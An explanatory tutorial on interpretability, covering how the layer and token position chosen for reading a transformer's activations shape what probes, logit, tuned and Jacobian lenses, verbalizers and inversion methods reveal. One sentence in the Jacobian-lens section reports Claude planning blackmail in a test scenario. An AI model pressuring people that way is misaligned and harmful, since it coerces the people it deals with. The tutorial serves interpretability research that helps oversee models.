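# Choosing the layer and token position when explaining a language model's activations

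## What is an activation, and what do "final layer" and "last token" mean?

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute these probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector, a list of thousands of numbers, for every token in the text. Interpretability researchers call these vectors activations and try to work out what information they carry. Some train small classifiers on them, some convert them into words from the model's vocabulary, and more recently some have used a second language model to describe them in plain sentences.

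Almost none of these methods take in every activation at once, so a researcher has to choose a layer and a position in the text. The usual choice is the final layer at the last token, which is easy to extract and feeds directly into the next-token prediction. The choice matters because activations elsewhere in the same run can carry other information. The terms "final layer" and "last token" are also less precisely defined than they sound.

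### One prompt, from text to prediction

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that teaches interpretability to non-experts, uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which a competent model continues with "Rome". The model first splits the prompt into tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four. If each of the other six words takes one token, the prompt has ten tokens, with "of" at position 10.

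Write h(l,t) for the activation at layer l and position t. Layer 0 is the embedding, a starting vector that the model looks up for each token. From there the vectors pass through L transformer blocks, and each block has two parts. Its attention part computes a set of weights over positions, then adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights; this is how information moves from one token to another. The feed-forward part works on a single position at a time, with two matrices and a non-linear function between them. The block adds both results to the vector that came in:

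h(l,t) = h(l−1,t) + a(l,t) + f(l,t)

Here a(l,t) is the attention result, which depends on h(l−1,1) up to h(l−1,t), and f(l,t) is the feed-forward result, which depends only on h(l−1,t) + a(l,t). Because blocks add to the vector instead of replacing it, researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole architecture this way.

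Modern models also normalise the vector before each part of a block. The common recipe, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Llama 2 and others use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. One more normalisation follows the last block, and then a matrix U, the unembedding, produces one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary:

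scores(t) = Norm(h(L,t)) · U

A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model does this at every position, so the vector at "in" yields a prediction for the word after "in". To continue the text, the software uses only the prediction at "of", the last token. To write a second word, it appends the first one to the prompt and runs the model again. Chat interfaces hide the predictions at earlier positions, and the idea that the model predicts at every position confused participants in a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for thirteen philosophy graduate students.

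The sum in a(l,t) stops at t. This restriction, called causal masking, means that an activation can depend only on its own token and earlier ones. The vector at "The" is therefore the same at every layer whether "Colosseum" or "Eiffel Tower" follows. No vector before position 5 can depend on the full name "Colosseum", and only the vector at position 10 can depend on the full prompt. The architecture permits this dependence, but one has to measure how much of the prompt the vector at position 10 reflects.

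### The size of the grid

A site is one pair of layer and position. A 32-layer model that processes 200 tokens has 32 × 200 = 6,400 block outputs, and one site is about 0.016% of them. A forum answer, *Embeddings from llama2*, shows that the software returns 33 vectors for each token in Llama 2 (the embedding plus one per block), each with 4,096 entries. The block outputs for 200 tokens therefore contain about 26 million numbers, and a single site contains 4,096 of them.

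The percentage is a share of the vectors, not of the information they carry. The vectors overlap heavily in content, because neighbouring layers at one position differ only by what a single block added, and attention copies information between positions. The count also leaves out the outputs of attention heads and of the feed-forward part, which can be read before the block adds them to the stream. To include these, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, index an activation by layer, position and model component. When no component is specified, "activation" means the residual-stream vector at the end of a block.

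### Five things to do with an activation

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether the answer the model just gave is correct. Training it requires labelled examples, and its output is a score.

The logit lens needs no training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an earlier activation, h(l,t), instead of h(L,t), as if the remaining blocks added nothing. The result is a ranking of vocabulary tokens. Lincroft and colleagues show an example at layer 20 on the token "Tower" in an Eiffel Tower prompt, where "France" ranks first and "Paris" third.

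A verbalizer is a language model that receives an activation in place of one of its input embeddings and describes it, or answers questions about it, in words. The best-known recent kind is part of the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The autoencoder also includes a reconstructor, a second network that turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can produce a vector close to the original activation. Each such verbalizer is trained for one layer of one model. For example, the baseline in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes as input the activation at a single token position at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B.

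Pooling combines several positions into one result, by averaging their activations, taking the highest probe score, or learning a weight for each token.

Unlike everything above, activation patching changes the model's computation. A researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores an activation, then runs the Colosseum prompt twice, first unchanged for comparison and then with the stored activation replacing the one at a chosen site. If the output shifts from "Rome" to "Paris", the stored activation was enough to produce the difference.

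### What "final layer" can mean

The last block outputs h(L,t), and the unembedding multiplies Norm(h(L,t)). Both vectors are called the "final layer", and papers differ on whether they include the normalisation. Ferrando and colleagues write the prediction as the last residual-stream vector times the unembedding, with no normalisation in the formula, while Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) include it in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The plots in *interpreting GPT* use the vector after LayerNorm has centred and rescaled it but before the learned scale and shift.

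Software has the same problem. Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the documentation of a widely used library, warns that the last entry of the list "hidden_states" (another name for activations) may differ from "last_hidden_state", because some models normalise or otherwise process the latter. In *Last layer hidden state*, a GPT-2 user on the company's forum asks whether the last of the model's thirteen vectors comes from before or after the final LayerNorm. The name doesn't make this clear. Modular, which makes software for running models, offers one option for every token's hidden states and another for the same states after the final norm.

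Normalisation discards the vector's overall length and rescales its entries, so a probe trained on one version will not generally work on the other. Applying the logit lens to an already normalised vector normalises it twice. If only the last entry in the list has gone through the final norm, a jump in probe accuracy there may come from the norm rather than the last block. A quick way to check whether a vector is already normalised is to multiply it by the unembedding and see if the result equals the model's own scores, though this can fail for models that rescale their scores afterwards. It is best to use "final layer" for h(L,t), the vector before the norm, and to say explicitly when you mean the normalised vector.

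Tools also number layers differently. Hugging Face's list of hidden states starts with the embeddings as entry 0, so entry 20 is the output of the twentieth block. That same block is block 19 in a tool that numbers blocks from zero.

### What "last token" can mean

Suppose a user asks a chat model "Where is the Colosseum?" and it replies "The Colosseum is in Rome." Before the model runs, chat software wraps each message in template tokens that mark whose turn it is. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) divides such a transcript into the input, which ends with the last content token; the boundary, which is the template tokens between that token and the reply; and the output. "Last token" can refer to a token in any of these three parts, or to one outside them.

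| "Last token" as | In the example | Text that can affect the activation |
|---|---|---|
| End of the user's text | the question mark | the question and whatever precedes it |
| End of the chat template | the final token of the marker that opens the model's turn | the same, plus the template tokens |
| Latest token during the reply | "in", if one stops there | all of that, plus the reply so far |
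| Last generated token | the full stop, or the marker that ends the reply | the whole exchange |
| End of a truncated training text | no counterpart | a snippet up to an arbitrary cut |

Which token counts as "last" affects the results. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect whether a model's answer was wrong and compared token positions, choosing the best layer for each. They scored the probes by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a probe on Mistral-7b-instruct reached 0.76 at the final token of the prompt and 0.71 at the last generated token. On Llama3-8b-instruct, the last generated token gave the higher score, 0.81 compared with 0.77. Two papers could both report "last-token" results on the same data and disagree only because they used different positions. Orgad and colleagues also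 point out that a vector at the end of the prompt cannot reflect the particular reply that follows, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones when the model answers the same question differently on different tries.

The truncated text in the bottom row comes from verbalizer training. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut ordinary text snippets at random points, take the activation at the final remaining token, and teach the verbalizer to summarize the text up to there. That token is last only because they cut the text there, and it may fall in the middle of a sentence. The reconstructor places the description inside its own fixed prompt and takes the activation at the last token of that prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that this is different from the state at the position where the original activation arose.

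Generation also causes an off-by-one error. The model predicts each token from the position before it, so the activation that produced "Rome" is at "in". "Rome" has no activation until the software feeds it back into the model. If the software stops as soon as the model produces an end marker, the marker never gets an activation, and the last one available is at the full stop. It is safest to take "last token" to mean the latest position the model has processed when the activation is read, and to state which token that is.

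### Present, readable, used

People who say that an activation "contains" information about a property may mean that the vector varies systematically with that property, that a given method can read the information from the vector, or that the model uses the information, so that changing it would change the output. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

The logit lens can fail to read information that is present in a vector, so an uninformative reading is weak evidence that the information is absent. *interpreting GPT* illustrates this with a hypothetical model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the previous layer's vector in some arbitrary way. No information is lost, but the logit lens would return nonsense because the unembedding no longer fits the coordinates. Belrose and colleagues found a similar problem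 in two open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers, the lens's top guess was often just the input token, even though later blocks compute a prediction from those same vectors.

Asking the model doesn't help much either. Orgad and colleagues found cases where a probe could pick out the correct answer from the activations while the model kept generating a wrong one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* builds tests around such gaps. One tests whether a verbalizer can name an essay writer's native language from activations when the model can't or won't state it.

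A successful reading is better evidence that the activation contains the information, but it is harder to interpret when the reader is itself a language model. A verbalizer might recover the nearby text from the activation and then infer something the activation doesn't contain. It may also make things up; Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report descriptions with verifiably false claims about the input. Torrielli and colleagues controlled for text recovery by using copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hint at its own secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They gave the copies identical prompts that contained none of the words. Over the tokens that the copies had in common, the verbalizer named a copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Because the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

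None of this shows that the model uses the information found in an activation. Belrose and colleagues note that probes can detect features that play no part in the model's performance, so researchers usually test for use with an intervention such as patching. When Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 activation at "Tower" into the Colosseum run, the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". This showed that the activation affected the prediction, which a list of top-ranked tokens could not have shown. A patch with no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in several places.

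Sometimes the architecture shows, without an experiment, that an activation can't affect a particular prediction. For example, the unembedding turns the final-layer activation at "city" in the Colosseum prompt into a good prediction of the word after "city", so that information is present and easy to read. But no attention follows the last block, so nothing in that activation can affect what the model predicts after "of".

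## Why is the final layer at the last token so often read, and what does it contain?

The final-layer activation at the last token is the only one that the unembedding turns into a prediction of the next token. This is the main theoretical reason for reading it, though convenience probably matters as much.

### One vector per text

Texts differ in length, but a classifier needs inputs of a fixed size. Reading only the last token provides one: a one-line question and a ten-page report each produce 4,096 numbers in Llama 2. Causal masking also makes the last token the only position whose activation can depend on the whole prompt.

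Saving only this vector also takes much less storage. At two bytes per number, one vector takes about 8 kilobytes, while the block outputs for 200 tokens and 32 layers take about 52 megabytes. For 10,000 such texts, that is 82 megabytes compared with 524 gigabytes. The final layer's vector can also be turned into words without guesswork. The logit lens is an approximation at every earlier layer, but at the final layer it performs the model's own last step and returns its actual prediction.

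Researchers use the last token more consistently than they use the final layer. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) trained probes to predict properties such as whether two words rhyme, using the last token's vector to represent the entire prompt. They call this a common starting point and cite earlier probing work on truthfulness, sentiment and word structure. Wehner and colleagues, whose survey draws on more than 130 papers, also list the last token as a common choice, but they describe collecting activations from all layers as common practice. Liao and Shi probed six depths, and the final layer scored below the best one for every model and task.

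The reason to read the final layer in particular is its link to the output. For example, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) studies the final vector at the last token because it "alone drives next-token prediction". This is correct, but it guarantees less about the vector's contents than one might expect.

### What has to pass through the vector

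The model computes the next-token probabilities from the final-layer activation at the last token, h(L,T), as softmax(Norm(h(L,T)) · U). The normalisation and the unembedding U are the same for every prompt, so anything that changes the probabilities must also change h(L,T), whether it is a word in the prompt, a fact the model recalled or a patch a researcher applied at an earlier layer.

This makes activation patching trivial at this site. Copying the final-layer vector at the last token from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum run makes the model predict "Paris", with exactly the same output probabilities as in the Eiffel Tower run. This would happen in any transformer, so it doesn't show where the model worked out the city.

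The guarantee also covers only the combined effect on the next token. Suppose a chat model is about to begin its reply with "Sorry". The final vector must contain whatever makes "Sorry" likely. It may also show whether the model is refusing a dangerous request or apologising for a mistake, but it doesn't have to, because both could lead to the same probabilities for the first word.

### What the vector may leave out

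After the model picks "Rome" to follow "The Colosseum is in the city of", the software feeds it in at position 11. Attention at position 11 can read every earlier layer at "of", up to h(L−1,10), but not h(L,10), because no attention follows the last block. The final-layer vector at "of" therefore affects the rest of the text only through the choice of one token, which carries at most 15 bits with Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

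If the model has already worked out at "of" that it will mention Italy two words later, it can pass this to later tokens through the earlier layers at that position, without keeping it in h(L,10). Later tokens can also attend directly to "Colosseum", so much of what the model will need may never have to reach the last token.

During training, the loss is the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability, summed over positions. The vector h(L,T) affects only the term for the token right after T. The vector h(L−1,T) also affects the terms for all later tokens, because later positions attend to it. So training can reward the model for storing information that helps predict later tokens at layer L−1 and below, but it never rewards the final vector for holding more than the next prediction needs.

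A stricter version of this problem arises in image classifiers. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) studies vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and process each patch as a token. In most of these classifiers, the output stage reads only one special token at the last layer, so the training loss doesn't shape the other last-layer vectors. Schaffer and colleagues read the patches one layer earlier in those models, and at the last layer in models whose output stage uses the patches. In a language model, training does shape the final vector at every position, but only to predict one token.

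The final vector may still contain information that the model stored for later tokens, although nothing in the architecture or the training ensures this. The last block only adds to h(L−1,T), so it could remove that information only by adding roughly its negative, or hide it by adding something that makes it hard to pick out.

Two kinds of model are exceptions. Some have extra output heads that predict tokens further ahead (multi-token prediction). If those heads read the final vector, training pushes it to carry information about more than the next token. Other models feed the final vector back in as the next input, in place of a chosen token's embedding, so h(L,T) becomes h(0,T+1) and every later position can draw on it. It helps to check whether a new model belongs to either group before reading its activations.

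### From the scores back to the vector

The map from the final vector to the scores is simple enough that one can nearly invert it. Let x be the normalised final vector, with D entries, and let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The matrix U has a column uᵢ, also with D entries, for each token i, and the token's score is the product x · uᵢ. In Llama 2 7B, D is 4,096 and V is 32,000, so the scores give 32,000 linear equations for 4,096 unknowns. These equations determine x if U has rank D, meaning that 4,096 of its columns are linearly independent.

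Probabilities contain slightly less information than scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. Differences between log-probabilities get around this:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = x · (uᵢ − uⱼ)

A toy model with D = 2 and x = (2, 1) has columns (1, 1) for "Rome", (1, 0) for "Milan", (0, 1) for "Paris" and (0, 0) for "the". The scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The log-probability of "Milan" minus that of "the" is 2, the first entry of x. The same difference for "Paris" is 1, the second entry. These three probabilities are enough to recover x, so the one for "Rome" adds no information.

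Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. Someone who doesn't know U can recover the vector from D + 1 log-probabilities, up to multiplication by an unknown D × D matrix. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a vocabulary of 100,277, they estimate that about 4,600 log-probabilities are enough.

The recovery depends on U having full rank, which theorems of this kind often assume. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) states in a footnote that the scores occupy a space of at most D dimensions, and of exactly D only if the matrices have full rank. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) likewise gives D as an upper limit. Even at full rank, some directions in x may barely affect any score, so rounding can erase them. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) measures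 this with U's singular values, which show how strongly each direction in x affects the scores. The faster they fall off, the fewer directions matter in practice. Nazir and colleagues' method worked better with D + 100 randomly chosen tokens than with the first D in the vocabulary, probably because some of those first tokens have nearly dependent columns.

The full set of scores determines nearly everything in the normalised vector, but not the overall length that normalisation removed. Probabilities also lose the vector's component along a direction that raises all scores equally. The top 20 scores contain much less information, because they give only 20 equations for 4,096 unknowns, plus the fact that every other token scored lower.

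The same algebra makes it harder to distinguish information that is present from information that the model uses. If U has full rank, any change to the normalised final vector changes at least one score, though possibly only for tokens that the model would almost never produce.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested whether an early word leaves a trace in later next-token probabilities. They took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym, and compared the probabilities with and without the swap at growing distances from it. A measure that gives most weight to likely tokens can fall to zero as the distance grows. But when they compared the 16-bit probabilities bit by bit, differences remained, many of them in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. This shows that the early word leaves a trace, but it is weak evidence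 that anyone could identify the word from it, since almost any disturbance will flip some of the low-order bits.

### How much unasked information survives

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, used probes to test how much can be read from the scores. They used three models that accept images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B. Each model received a picture and a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word". At the last token of the prompt, the model only has to output "Yes" or "No", so most of the picture's content is irrelevant to the next token.

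One set of pictures came from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes. Fedzechkina and colleagues took 2,400 of them, each with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders that vary in colour, size and material. The other set came from MSCOCO, a collection of ordinary photographs. They then trained linear probes to predict features of the picture from three sources:

- The residual-stream activation, at whichever layer gave the best result.
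- The tuned-lens trajectory. The tuned lens is a version of the logit lens that first adjusts each layer's activation with a learned map. For "Yes" and "No", it gives two scores per layer, or 2L numbers in all, with L between 33 and 41 depending on the model.
- The top scores at the final layer. "Top" here means the tokens that reached the highest scores anywhere in the training data, so the probe sees the same tokens for every question.

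The table below shows the results for LLaVA-7B on CLEVR. The other two models show a similar pattern. The first four columns give the probe's accuracy on the object that the question asks about. The last column gives the average error in counting the other objects, so lower is better.

| Source | Colour | Shape | Material | Size | Counting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
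| Activation, best layer | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Tuned-lens trajectory, 2L numbers | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 1.19 |
| Top 2 final scores | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.78 |
| Top 2L final scores | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| Top 15L final scores | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Top 2L, only 20 visible per question | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.54 |

A probe given only the scores for "Yes" and "No" learns almost nothing about the object, as should be the case for a yes/no answer. With 2L scores (66 to 82 numbers), a probe does about as well as one trained on the trajectory, which requires access to every layer. With 15L scores, it comes close to the best activation on most features of the object. The last row imitates a commercial API that returns only the 20 highest scores, with all other scores set to the lowest of those 20. Accuracy falls considerably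 but stays above chance.

Photographs gave similar results. When the question was about something else, a probe on LLaVA-7B's best activation predicted with 0.94 accuracy whether the picture contained a person. A probe on the top two scores was at chance (0.50), but accuracy rose to 0.84 with 2L scores and 0.92 with 10L.

Some of these numbers are less impressive than they look because the questions reveal some of the features. Every question names the object's shape, so a probe can score 1.00 on shape if the vector merely reflects the wording. Most questions also contain one adjective, often a colour, so Fedzechkina and colleagues split the results by whether the question mentioned the feature. Probes predicted unmentioned features well from only about half as many scores as the model has layers, though they predicted mentioned features better. The wording may also hint at the number of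 other objects, because the questions use just enough adjectives to single out one object, and crowded scenes tend to need more of them.

The activation row uses the best layer, which was always an intermediate one, so the experiment gives no precise figure for the final layer. According to an appendix, the final layer is typically comparable with the best, but the only support is a plot that covers just image noise and features of the object in question.

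However, the rows for the final scores do set a minimum for how well a probe on the whole final vector could in principle do. Those scores are a linear function of the normalised final vector, so a linear probe on them is also a linear probe on that vector, restricted to a few hundred directions. For LLaVA-7B, the object's colour is therefore about as readable at the final layer as at any other. The count of other objects is harder to judge. Its error rises from 0.66 at the best layer to 0.87 with 15L scores, but the final layer may have lost some of that information or the chosen scores may have missed it.

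### Recovering the prompt from the prediction

Morris and colleagues were the first to try to recover an entire prompt, rather than one feature of it, from a language model's next-token probabilities. They trained a 222-million-parameter model, the inverter, on about two million instructions paired with the probabilities that Llama 2 7B produced after reading them. It exactly reproduced 27% of new instructions of the same kind. For the chat version of Llama 2, an inverter reproduced 23% of prompts from the probabilities, while one trained on sampled text reproduced none. Reconstruction stayed poor until the inverter had nearly all of the 32,000 probabilities, which fits the argument above about top scores.

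The inverter could recover a prompt's structure but get the names wrong. Given a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*, it returned a question of the same form about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. It had filled in plausible names, much as a verbalizer may do when it describes an activation. On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, exact recovery fell to about 10% for coding tasks and 6% for a set of conversational requests.

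Nazir and colleagues improved on this by using the final vector in compressed form. With a single prediction from Llama 2, their inverter recovered 27.0% of prompts exactly, compared with 26.6% for the older method, which uses all 32,000 probabilities. This is good evidence that the compression loses little. Using more predictions produced a larger gain, raising exact recovery for the chat version of Llama 2 from 24% with one prediction to 51% with 64 consecutive ones.

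Their explanation is that some parts of the prompt may not surface until later in the model's reply. This fits the idea that each final vector is mainly used to predict the next token. But the result doesn't show that the first vector lacked the information, because the inverter may have failed to extract it. The extra predictions also reveal the text of the reply, which can repeat parts of the prompt. *PTP* (2026) goes further and trains a model to generate the prompt backwards from the text of a reply, with no access to scores.

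### Different vectors for different prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues make the much stronger claim that the final vector at the last token identifies the whole prompt. They prove that, with probability one, no two different prompts within the model's context length produce exactly the same vector. The proof assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous distribution and that training takes a finite number of gradient steps.

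Nikolaou and colleagues consider two different prompts and define g(θ) as the squared distance between their final vectors when the model has weights θ. Because the operations in a transformer are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), g is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that random weights have probability zero of landing in it. To rule out the first case, they construct weights for which the two vectors differ, for example by making the last position attend almost entirely to the first token at which the prompts diverge. They then show that gradient descent can't concentrate a spread-out distribution of weights on the thin set, so the two vectors still differ with probability one after training.

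They also looked for collisions in trained models and found none at any layer among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two last-token vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 at the final one, both well above their collision threshold of one millionth. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, compared the results and again found no collisions.

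The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round, so its guarantee doesn't carry over unchanged to the vectors a researcher stores. A vector of 4,096 entries at 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, or about 17 bits per token, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, and some prompts must produce the same vector. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so this is no reason to expect two real texts to share a vector.

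Even if an activation uniquely identifies a prompt, it may be hard to recover the prompt from it. Similarly, a cryptographic hash almost always differs between two files, yet nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) separates three senses in which a model might be invertible. Typical language models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because components such as normalisation map different vectors to the same result, but they are invertible on real inputs. In the third, practical sense, a model is invertible if someone can find a function that performs the inversion.

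Nikolaou and colleagues provide a practical method for recovering a prompt, but it needs the activations at every position of one layer. Their algorithm, SIPIT, tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until the model reproduces the observed vector, keeps that token and moves on to the next position. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds on average. With only the last token's vector, one can't check the tokens one at a time. They write that recovery from that vector alone is possible in principle but that an efficient method is nontrivial, and they leave it to future work.

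They also conclude that when a probe fails, it isn't because the information is missing. This is right if a vector "contains" everything that follows from the prompt. By that definition, if the prompt includes a 300-digit number, the vector contains its prime factors, even if the model could never compute them. But a researcher who trains a probe usually wants to know whether the model has made a property explicit enough to use, and a failed probe is still some evidence that it hasn't. The result also doesn't favour the final layer, since the tests found no collisions at the other layers either.

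The result is also compatible with the earlier argument that the final vector may leave out what the model has stored for later tokens. In principle, one could recover that information by reconstructing the prompt from the final vector and running the model again, because the information depends only on the prompt and the weights. But anyone who can do that can read the other layers and tokens directly.

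## What do earlier layers show that the final layer does not?

At the last token, the final layer's vector only has to support the next-token prediction. Earlier layers at the same token often show steps that led to that prediction, including facts the model uses but does not output. Whether a researcher sees these steps depends on the layer and on the method for turning the activation into words.

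### The logit lens

Because each block adds to the residual stream, the final vector is the vector at layer l plus everything the later blocks add:

h(L,t) = h(l,t) + [a(l+1,t) + f(l+1,t) + … + a(L,t) + f(L,t)]

The logit lens drops the part in brackets and computes Norm(h(l,t)) · U. This works well if the later blocks add little, or if they mostly strengthen tokens that already score highly.

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 blocks, as it processed part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The top-ranked token tended to be nonsense in the earliest layers, then a word of the right grammatical kind, and then a good guess. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the prediction changed from "autoreceptor" in earlier layers to "autoregressive" in later ones. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why the unembedding produces sensible tokens from earlier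 vectors. Each block adds to the vector, so it can easily leave most of it unchanged, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

The logit lens approximation is worst in early layers, where it skips most of the model's computation. Later blocks may also add roughly the same vector whatever the text, and the lens leaves this vector out. If the vector normally lowers the scores of rare tokens, the lens will put those tokens at the top. The list may then look like a strange early guess, although it only reflects the missing correction.

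Some information reaches the last token only in very late layers. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the ranking only in the last few layers. Here the final layer shows something that the middle layers at the same token do not, at least through this lens.

### The tuned lens

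Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

scores = Norm(A_l h(l,t) + b_l) · U

Training adjusts the matrix A_l and the constant vector b_l to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The vector can approximate the average of what the later blocks add, and the matrix can translate between the coordinates of different layers. For a model with 4,096-entry vectors, each layer's matrix and vector contain about 16.8 million numbers in total.

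The tuned lens predicts the model's final output, and an accurate prediction can hide the intermediate steps. Suppose a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". An activation that represents "spider" is strong evidence that the answer will be 8, so training favors decoding that activation as "8" instead of "spider".

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. The paper numbers layers by depth from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. To reach the answer "red" on one prompt, the model first had to identify Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens showed only fragments before layer 58, then "Mars", and then "red".

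They also found that in roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix has almost no effect. Its advantage over the logit lens there comes from the constant it adds, which is the same for every text. A better prediction from the tuned lens at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the activation there already contains the answer.

Both lenses end with the step the model uses to choose its next token, so they suit content that already resembles a possible next word. But an activation may also encode a relation between two people, or how far along a line the text is, without raising the score of any particular token.

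### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a third lens, which measures how changes to an activation affect the output. Its map is an average of derivatives:

J_l = average of ∂h(L,t′) / ∂h(l,t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

scores = Norm(J_l h(l,t)) · U

Each derivative is a matrix, called a Jacobian, that gives how much each entry of the final vector at t′ would change after a tiny change to each entry of h(l,t). Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over a thousand 128-token text sequences. The formula becomes the logit lens if J_l is set to the identity matrix.

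Averaging over many texts keeps the intermediate steps visible. Strengthening "spider" makes "8" more likely in the question about legs, but in most other texts it makes the word "spider" more likely, either immediately or later on. The average mostly reflects this more common effect, so the lens labels the activation "spider".

In practice, their default version for Sonnet 4.5 measures the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last block sometimes added noise to the readings. They suggest that the last block may mainly calibrate next-token probabilities and contain less meaning, which is another reason to be wary of the final layer.

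The comparison of the three lenses uses six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model has to work out a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A lens scores well if it ranks that word highly at any layer.

| Lens | Map applied before the final norm and unembedding | Finding the unspoken word | Matching the model's next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | none | second | second through most layers |
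| Tuned lens | a learned matrix and constant | worst | best |
| Jacobian lens | the average derivative | best | worst through most layers |

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and word associations, and larger for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typos. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry sets, where the next token is only a full stop or a line break. The test counts a hit at any layer, so researchers can use it to learn whether the word is readable somewhere, but not which layer to pick.

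The Jacobian lens still has one vector per vocabulary token, so it handles names longer than one token badly. When Claude was planning blackmail in a test scenario, the lens returned "black" and "ext". Its output is also just a list of words, which doesn't show how the concepts relate. As a commenter on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out, this kind of method finds the variables a model holds, and we shouldn't expect it to show much about how the model computes them.

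### Middle-layer readings that differ from the output

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". When they applied the Jacobian lens at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly", the top word across a range of layers was "orange". In the last few layers, the top word was instead "edly", the fragment that the model had to write next. A reading from the final layer alone would have suggested that the model was only copying.

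They also changed such words to test whether the model uses them. When they replaced the "spider" component of the activations with "ant" at every token in the question about legs, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17 points earlier on the 100-point depth scale than swapping the answer. If the "spider" vector already contained some of "8", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The gap is good evidence that the model computed the animal before the number.

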